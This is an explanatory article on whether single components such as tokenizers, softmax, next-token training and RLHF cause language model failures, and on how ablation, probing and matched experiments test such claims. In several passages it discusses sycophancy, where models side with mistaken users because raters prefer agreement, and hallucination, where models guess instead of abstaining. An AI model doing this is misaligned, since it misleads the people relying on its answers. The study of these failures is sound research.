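# How well single-mechanism explanations of language model failures hold up

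## What does it mean to blame one component for a language model's failure?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their failures include inventing birthdays, miscounting letters and agreeing with users who are wrong. Researchers and commentators often give such a failure a single-mechanism explanation, a claim that one component produces it, such as the program that cuts text into pieces or the reward that steers training. A component can belong to the model itself, to the rule that picks each next piece of text, or to the training, which includes the data and the grading of the model's answers.

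The parts of a language model may not separate cleanly. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers without technical training, Barolo (2026) divides language models into six parts but concedes that the division is somewhat arbitrary because the parts are intertwined in practice. Blaming one part for a failure assumes that it can be distinguished from the others, so it helps to know what each part does.

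### From a question to an answer

When a user asks a language model "How many r's are in strawberry?", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, so the model receives tokens rather than letters. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and they come from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most tokenizers get that vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that gives frequent strings their own token and leaves rare ones in fragments. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into three tokens, the last of them "berry", according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). The model uses each token's identifying number to look up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The identifying number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so if the model has that information, it learned it from text during training.

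The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred of them. Each layer contains attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, and most current language models are transformers. For every position the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Multiplying one position's query with another position's key gives a score, which is high when the two match. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

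$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one. They also never reach exactly zero unless some other score is infinitely higher, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out, so a position with nothing relevant to offer still gets a share. The output of attention is the average of the values under these weights:

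$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>* keeps the scores from growing so large that training becomes very slow. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small network processes each position separately.

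The output layer converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Because a transformer uses softmax in two places, a writer who blames "softmax" for a failure should say which one they mean.

Decoding means choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability, usually after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result, until it chooses a token that marks the end. This loop is autoregressive decoding. If the first token of the answer is "2", the model computes every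 later token with that "2" in its input.

### How training shapes the answer

The first and largest stage is pretraining, on trillions of tokens of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard next-token loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathrm{loss}(x) = -\log P_\theta(x_1) - \log P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) - \dots - \log P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

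The text *x* comes from the training data and has *T* tokens. *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which training changes to lower the average loss over all the texts. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

The tokens after the bar in that formula always come from the training text. Even if the model would have predicted the third token incorrectly, it is given the correct one when it predicts the fourth. This is called teacher-forcing. In use, the model has only its own output to predict from. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, can lead to a cascade of errors.

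Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given Lambert's example prompt, "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to reply that the capital is Paris. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but counts only the response tokens. Blaming "the next-token loss" for a failure therefore doesn't specify which of these two stages, with their very different data, is at fault.

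Preference optimization usually follows, using judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model *r* to those judgments. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers response *y<sub>c</sub>* to response *y<sub>r</sub>* as σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>c</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>r</sub>*)), where *x* is the prompt and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that solves

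$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes the new model's probabilities for moving away from those of the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>. The smaller β is, the further the new model can move to increase its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. A fault that comes from the raters' judgments should persist when DPO replaces RLHF, but a fault specific to the reward model may not.

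Developers also train many recent models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

### The failures and their suspects

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The honest response would have been to abstain by saying "I don't know".

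A language model is sycophantic when it shifts its answer toward what the user says or seems to want, against the evidence. For example, a sycophantic model might answer "yes" to "I'm fairly sure 51 is prime, right?", even though 51 is 3 times 17.

The reasoning errors are a mixed group:

- **Spelling:** giving "strawberry" two r's. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that leading models now get the plain question right, but in November 2025 slight variations of it could still trip them.
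- **Arithmetic:** dropping a carry in a long addition.
- **Counting:** reporting twelve items in a list of eleven.
- **Planning:** taking the wrong path at a junction because only the far end of each path shows which one leads to the goal.
- **Recalling facts in reverse:** naming a celebrity's mother correctly, but failing to name the celebrity when given the mother. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

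Loss of variety shows up across many responses. For example, a model asked for a joke twenty times may tell the same three jokes. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists mode collapse, an extreme form of this loss, among the documented failures of RLHF.

| Component blamed | Failure | Supposed link |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in attention | Attention sinks: heavy weight on an uninformative token, often the first | The weights must sum to one, so surplus weight has to go somewhere |
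| Tokenizer | Spelling and arithmetic errors | The model receives chunks, with no direct view of letters or digits |
| Tokenizer or attention | Miscounted lists | Items break into fragments, or attention spreads too thin over a long list |
| Next-token loss with teacher-forcing | Planning errors | Seeing the start of the correct answer lets the model fit the rest without learning to plan |
| Next-token loss | Reversal curse | Text that runs from A to B trains the model to predict B from A only |
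| Attention or left-to-right decoding | Hallucination | Attention misses the relevant text, or one wrong token leads to more |
| Training statistics and all-or-nothing grading | Hallucination | Some facts have no pattern to learn, and a guess scores better than "I don't know" |
| RLHF reward | Sycophancy | Raters prefer answers that agree with them |
| RLHF reward | Loss of variety | Optimization concentrates on a few high-scoring kinds of response |

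Writers blame single components with very different degrees of confidence. Barolo states without qualification that models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they never saw the letters. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter-level tasks, treats the same idea as a common conjecture that needs testing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims necessity in its title. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) sets out to test only whether human feedback "contributes to" sycophancy, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls that feedback a natural candidate. The same evidence can support the claim that a component contributes to a failure and refute the claim that it is necessary.

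### Four meanings of "cause"

A component is *necessary* for a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. It is *sufficient* if adding it brings the failure about. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, shows how the two come apart with the stock example of a match, oxygen and a fire. The fire needs both, so by the test of necessity they are equally responsible. Pearl separates them with the probability of sufficiency:

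$$PS = P\left(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0,\, Y=0\right)$$

The score is how often the outcome *Y* would appear if the factor *X* were added to situations where both are absent. The match's score is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, and oxygen's is roughly the probability that someone is striking a match. If oxygen is present 999 times in 1,000 and a match is struck once in 1,000, the match scores 0.999 and oxygen scores 0.001.

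Few components of a language model are likely to be sufficient for a failure on their own, so a weaker notion from the philosopher J. L. Mackie often fits better. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a course handout, defines an INUS condition as an insufficient but necessary part of a larger condition, which is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Tokenization may be an INUS condition for miscounting letters. Coarse tokens and training text that seldom spells words out might together be enough to cause the mistake, although neither would be enough alone and some quite different combination could also cause it.

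The other two meanings depend on whether the failure existed before the component was added. A component *originates* a failure if the failure was absent without it, and *amplifies* a failure if it makes an existing one larger. Suppose a model gives in to mistaken users in 30% of conversations after RLHF. RLHF originated the behavior if the model never did this before, and amplified it if the model already did so in 20% of conversations. In the second case, removing RLHF would leave the 20%, so most of the failure would still need an explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines this question for sycophancy by comparing SFT data with preference data as possible sources. We would also expect amplification if post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains, a view Lambert calls the elicitation theory. He thinks the theory fits light post-training better than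 the heavy post-training that frontier models now get.

The same distinction applies to a popular argument about next-token prediction. If a model errs on each token with probability ε, it gets a response of *L* tokens entirely right with probability of about (1 − ε)<sup>*L*</sup>. With ε at 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error exceeds 0.86. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept the arithmetic but object that it assumes the model has already learned to predict each next token well. On their account, autoregressive decoding multiplies small errors but does not explain where they came from. They argue that errors can originate in teacher-forcing, which can keep a model from learning an accurate next-token predictor.

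Kalai and colleagues similarly divide their explanation of hallucination into two parts, though people often quote only one. They argue that pretraining causes the errors and that grading makes them persist afterwards by penalizing "I don't know".

When several factors contribute to an outcome, people tend to pick out one as "the" cause. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses several rationales for this, including that the chosen factor is the best one to intervene on. An engineer who says that the tokenizer causes spelling errors may mean that changing it would be the best fix, which could be true even if other factors also contribute.

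### Why "every error passes through attention" explains nothing

Some statements about components are true whether the model's answer is right or wrong. For example, every error in a transformer passes through attention, because every output does. This includes both the wrong birthday and "Paris" when a model correctly names the capital of France. No possible error could disprove the statement, and knowing that attention was involved doesn't help predict whether an answer is right or explain why the model knows the capital but not the birthday.

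Most fires need oxygen, but people don't usually blame oxygen for a fire. Woodward notes evidence that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it is always present. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues respond to the complaint that language models produce only one word at a time by pointing out that human speakers do too. They argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, this fact is no more significant for models than for people.

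A claim about attention becomes testable once it names a property of attention, a particular failure and a contrasting case without that property. For example, one claim is that transformers put heavy weight on an uninformative first token because softmax weights must sum to one, and that they would stop doing so if a function without that constraint replaced softmax. A researcher can train a model with such a function and check its attention weights. The claim is wrong if the first token still receives most of the weight.

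## What evidence would show that one component is the cause?

Training a model without softmax and then checking its attention weights is an intervention, because the researcher changes one thing and sees whether the failure changes too. On Woodward's account of causation, which rests on this idea, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the change has to be "surgical", so that it can affect Y only by way of X. In one of its examples, the experimenter in a drug trial gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of a placebo effect.

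Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention on X to show that X causes Y. The intervention alone must set the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. The other causes of Y must stay as they were.

These conditions are hard to meet in a language model. Suppose an engineer replaces a tokenizer's long tokens with single characters, and the model then counts letters better. The change makes the letters visible, but it also makes each word take up several times as many positions. The model therefore does more computation per word, which could explain the improvement.

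### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. Its results are invented, and all concern the claim that coarse tokens make models miscount letters.

| Evidence | Invented result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | Models with coarser tokens miscount more | Something that goes along with coarse tokens matters |
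| Theorem | A proof that a certain kind of model cannot count letters inside tokens | The failure must occur wherever the assumptions hold |
| Prompt change | Putting spaces between the letters reduces errors | The model can do better with a different input |
| Ablation with a random baseline | Switching off certain parts removes the errors, and switching off random parts does not | This trained model depends on those parts when it errs |
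| Matched swap | Of two models trained alike, the one with characters errs less | The tokenizer affects whether training produces the failure |
| Dose-response | Errors rise steadily as tokens get longer | The failure follows the size of the change |
| Transfer | The same swap works in other model families | The claim holds beyond one model |

We can still learn less from a careless swap than from a careful ablation. The last two rows are mainly ways to extend another experiment.

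Comparing models with different tokenizers gives correlational evidence, because the models usually also differ in size, data and post-training. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. In Pearl's notation, *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of a storm when we see a low reading, and *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability when we force the needle to that reading. A single-mechanism explanation is a claim about the second probability.

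A theorem can prove that a failure must happen, which no experiment can do, but only for models that satisfy its assumptions. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes papers whose theorems don't support their main claims. One example is the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. It included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, roughly those whose loss has a single valley. But the paper was mainly about neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and the proof was later found to be wrong.

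Anyone with access to a chatbot can try changing the prompt. But as in a drug trial without a placebo, the change may have effects other than the one being tested. Typing "s t r a w b e r r y" changes the tokens, but it also makes the input longer and hints that the individual letters matter. A fairer test would compare this prompt with one that gives the same hint and leaves the word whole.

A matched swap avoids the hint, but it is only as reliable as the matching. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize papers that introduce several changes at once and report a better score without identifying which change was responsible. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements credited to new network designs came from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best. The two models in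 a swap therefore need the same tuning effort, though they may end up with different settings, because the best learning rate for one tokenizer may not be the best for another. Testing whether attention causes hallucination would require swapping the whole architecture, which leaves even more to match.

A recent finding about transformer layers illustrates both dose-response and transfer. Each layer adds a vector to a running total that passes through the network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer often subtracts part of what the previous layer added, although researchers have often assumed that later layers build on earlier ones. The cosine similarity between the vectors added by neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. When they changed the strength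 of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, which is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation. The effect appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, so a study of Llama alone would have wrongly suggested that it was general to transformers. Some fixes for miscounted lists also fail to transfer.

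### Switching parts off

Ablating part of a trained model takes far less compute than training a new one. Researchers can set the part's output to zero, patch in its output from a different input, or replace its computation with a simpler function. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats these as different interventions on the same causal model, and they can give different results. Zeroing the part can break the model altogether, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from it during training. If the model then produces gibberish, it will no longer agree with mistaken users, but that doesn't show that the part caused the sycophancy. To support that conclusion, the ablation has to remove the failure while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact.

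The ablation should also reduce errors more than removing random components does. Attention layers contain many heads, which run the attention operation in parallel, and removing almost any twenty of them may change some answers. Suppose that removing twenty chosen heads cuts errors by 8 points, and that removing twenty random heads cuts them by 3 points on average. If the random sets ranged from 0 to 12, the 8-point cut is weak evidence, because at least one random set did better. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions inside a network with random ones and accounts for this problem by scaling the results by how much the random controls vary.

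An ablation that changes almost nothing is hard to interpret too, because networks compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the most likely next token. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers that depend on the missing output might fail as well, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

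A later attention layer made up part of the difference by increasing its own contribution. Some of the small networks that follow attention, which normally push the top token's score down, made up more of it by pushing less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts are more likely to be robust to ablation, so a researcher who removes one part at a time could wrongly rule out the part responsible.

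Ablation can also show what a finished model relies on, but not whether the failure would have arisen if the model had been trained without that component. A model trained without it might learn to make the same mistake in another way.

### Finding information inside a network

Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word, but a linear probe can read the correct count from its activations. This does not by itself show that the model has the right count and that some later component loses it.

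But the probe may have learned to count by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this possibility on ELMo, an older language model, with probes that predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. ELMo could not have encoded these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing which word had which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

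$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on random labels, a gap (or "selectivity") of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

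*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task always gives it the same label, so the task may not resemble language much. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the approach as a way to tell whether high accuracy reflects the network or the probe.

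Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by changing the information inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes.

One such intervention is causal tracing, which researchers use to find where a model holds a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers that probability to 0.001, and then restores the original activations at one place in the network at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the activations restored at that place carry the fact.

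The place that tracing identifies is not necessarily the best place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. They used an editing method called ROME, which alters the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer they tried, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing added little for other editing methods too, at most 3.2 percentage points.

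Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which would let an edit to another layer override the stored version. They tested short factual prompts on two models with no more than 6 billion parameters, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Still, their result undermines the common inference that a component caused a failure if editing it fixes the failure, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

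Some researchers go further and look for a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself. But a network may contain many such circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a function with only four possible inputs.

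Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a toy network is very different from a language model, and training theirs on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should have to show that it does. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a behavior, but someone who says that a particular circuit *is* the cause needs a reason to prefer it to the others. The methods for finding circuits do not yet routinely provide such a reason, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field that develops them as still largely qualitative and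 dependent on human judgment.

### When two causes interact

Even perfect interventions may not yield a single number for how much of a failure a component causes. Suppose that a model answers 40% of questions incorrectly and that engineers suspect two components, A and B. They measure the error with each combination of fixes:

| | B as built | B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **A as built** | 40% | 10% |
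| **A fixed** | 10% | 5% |

Fixing A alone removes 30 of the 40 points of error, and so does fixing B alone. Added together, these effects would account for 150% of the error, but fixing both A and B removes only 35 points.

The causal effect of A depends on the state of B:

$$\text{effect of A} = \text{error}_{\,do(A=\text{built}),\,B} - \text{error}_{\,do(A=\text{fixed}),\,B}$$

Fixing A removes 30 points if B is left as built and 5 points if B is already fixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when causes don't simply add up, the size of one cause's effect has to be stated relative to a background of the others. Fixing A would never remove 17.5 points, even though engineers could average the two figures and credit each component with that amount, for a total of 35.

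The table shows that, if neither fix creates new errors, at least 25 points of the errors would disappear under either fix alone (30 + 30 − 35). These errors occur only when both faults are present. Two teams that each tested a different component would therefore each report having found the main cause, even though both experiments were sound.

Compensation produces the opposite pattern. If either fault alone is enough to cause most of the errors, the error rate might be 40% with no fixes, 38% with either fix alone, and 5% with both. Each team would then report that its component hardly matters, and only the run with both fixes would reveal the mistake. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional suspected component, so testing seven would take 128 runs.

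### Batch normalization: right component, wrong reason

Researchers can be right that a component matters and wrong about why. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, often makes neural networks train faster. It rescales each layer's inputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one across a small batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the faster training to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in later layers' inputs as earlier layers change during training.

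Lipton and Steinhardt use the claim that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift as their example of speculation presented as explanation. The original paper never said how to measure the shift, and later papers treated the idea as well known. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that such a vague idea is hard to falsify.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization improves training by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained an image classifier with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization step, with a mean and variance that changed at every step of training. This made the layer inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the same network without noise and much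 better than the one without batch normalization. Stable inputs were therefore not necessary for the benefit. The researchers also measured instability more broadly, as how much updates to earlier layers changed the direction in which a later layer should move. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the instability.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so training can safely take larger steps. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found no evidence of improved smoothness along the path that training takes. For one type of network, Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times the length of a training step, and the advantage disappeared at the true length. Batch normalization still sped up training in the later experiments, which used small datasets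 and, unlike most practical training, computed each step from all the data at once. The original explanation survives in teaching, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift.

Comparing networks with and without batch normalization was enough to show that it helps. Testing whether it helps by stabilizing layer inputs required disrupting that stability. Similarly, if a language model that reads characters counts letters better than an otherwise matched model that reads tokens, the tokenizer matters, but the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from access to individual letters.

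### A checklist for judging a claim

Someone who reads that a single component causes a failure can ask:

- Is the claim precise enough that some result would refute it?
- If it rests on a theorem, do real models satisfy the assumptions?
- What else changed along with the component, including length, computation and tuning?
- Would random changes of the same size have done as much?
- Did the model start getting the answers right, or did it just break?
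- Does the experiment concern where the failure came from, or only what a finished model relies on or how to repair it?
- Did anyone test the supposed link as well as the component?
- What happened when researchers changed the other suspects, separately and together?
- How much of the failure was left, and did the result hold in other model families?

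## Which failures does the softmax function cause?

A transformer uses softmax in attention and at its output layer. Critics say that softmax in attention forces surplus weight onto uninformative tokens and spreads weight too thinly over long inputs, and that softmax at the output layer limits which sets of probabilities a model can express. All three claims have mathematical support, but there is much less evidence that any of these effects makes a chatbot's answers worse.

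### Attention sinks

Many attention heads are useful only occasionally. According to *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, it puts its weight on an attention sink, in this case the contentless marker that begins the sequence. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

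An attention sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. The head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero, the output is close to zero too. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found signs of this in a model with 124 million parameters, where the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens.

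The necessity theorem concerns an artificial task modeled on such heads. Each sequence has a starting token, one trigger token at a random position *j*, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. All tokens except the first carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the content so far, and at every other position it must output zero. The theorem says that if a single-layer softmax model has a small enough worst-case error on this task, then with probability as close to 1 as desired,

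$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every position } i \ne j$$

where α<sub>i,1</sub> is the weight that position *i* gives the first token and ε can be as small as we like. The proof runs by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary position gives noticeable weight to another ordinary token. To output zero there, the model has to turn that token's content into almost nothing, but the trigger position needs the same content to compute the average. The first token has no content to preserve, so it is the only safe place for the weight.

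The proof assumes that the content comes from a continuous distribution and that the model consists only of attention layers with one head each. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink.

The same paper proves that ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. ReLU turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive scores unchanged, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Experiments on 16-token sequences agreed with the theory. At non-trigger positions, softmax models put nearly all their weight on the first token and ReLU models put almost none there, with comparable accuracy. This is good evidence for the supposed link as well as the component, because the proof for softmax extends to any attention function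 whose weights must add up to at least some fixed amount and never rise when a token is added to the input.

But softmax isn't enough to produce a sink. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that put heavy weight on the first token. The ratio was 46.0% in the standard model. It fell to 13.0% when they computed the training loss only at positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, although the model still used softmax. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 10.1. Sun and colleagues think that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 cut the ratio to 4.1%, but that model predicted text less well.

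Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, likewise removed almost all of the sink from a model of about one million parameters by changing only its training objective. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. That conclusion is too strong, because changing the attention function can also remove the sink. A function that forces weights to sum to one and training that rewards heads for sometimes doing nothing can both be necessary for the sink.

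### Extreme activations

The tokens that serve as sinks often have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. These large activations make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, because the available values have to cover a much wider range. The fact that sinks and large activations often occur together does not show that softmax causes both.

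Sun and colleagues showed that attention sinks and extreme activations can occur without each other. Adding a second normalization step after each block of the network cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. One of the models trained only on long-context positions had the opposite pattern, with a sink ratio of 8.0% and a largest activation of 42,365. Sun and colleagues attribute the extreme values mainly to the common practice of normalizing only the input to each block, which lets large outputs accumulate in the running total. Softmax may give a network a use for these values, but changing the normalization can remove them without changing softmax.

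### Do models improve without sinks?

Several replacements let a head assign less than its full weight. The simplest, softmax+1, adds one to the denominator:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose ten tokens all score −3. Softmax gives each of them 0.1, for a total of 1, but softmax+1 gives them a total of only 0.33. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the added one with a number that each head learns. Gated attention keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Softpick, which Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, introduced, gives a token no weight at all if its score is negative:

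$$\mathrm{Softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\,0)}{\sum_j \left|e^{x_j}-1\right|}$$

Zuhri and colleagues compared these functions in short training runs with 340-million-parameter models. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

| Attention function | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 |
| Softmax+1 | 16.4% | 84 |
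| Learned version in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 |

The runs were too short for meaningful benchmark scores, so the evidence on quality comes from longer ones. Wang trained matched models with and without the gpt-oss mechanism, using three random seeds at each size. The mechanism lowered the loss by 0.019 at 10 million parameters and by 0.005 at 124 million, the latter equivalent to a 0.5% drop in perplexity. At 350 million, the average reduction was 0.010, but almost all of it came from one of the three seeds. The share of attention that heads left unassigned grew from 12% in the smallest models to 54% in the largest. Wang suggests that larger standard models already get most of the same benefit from their attention sinks, which would explain why the mechanism improves large models so little even though they use it heavily.

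Gated attention brought a larger improvement in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Using more attention heads instead, which added as many parameters as the gate, lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

Besides removing sinks, the gate adds a nonlinear step between two linear ones, which lets the layer compute more kinds of function. When Qiu and colleagues put the gate on the value vectors instead, perplexity still fell to 5.82 although the first token kept 29.7% of the attention, so most of the gain didn't require removing most of the sink. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, gating cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% but improved perplexity by only 0.1. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce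 the gate's effect on sinks in their tiny models, which may have been too small.

The best evidence for a benefit that users would notice comes from long documents. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, Qiu and colleagues found that the gated model scored 79.8 and the standard one 79.5 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. They then extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models represent position. At that full length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the sink from the gate's other effects.

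Removing the attention sink from a trained model is a different intervention, and usually a bad one. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the starting token can substantially degrade models that learned to rely on it, even though some of the heads that attend to it may be expendable.

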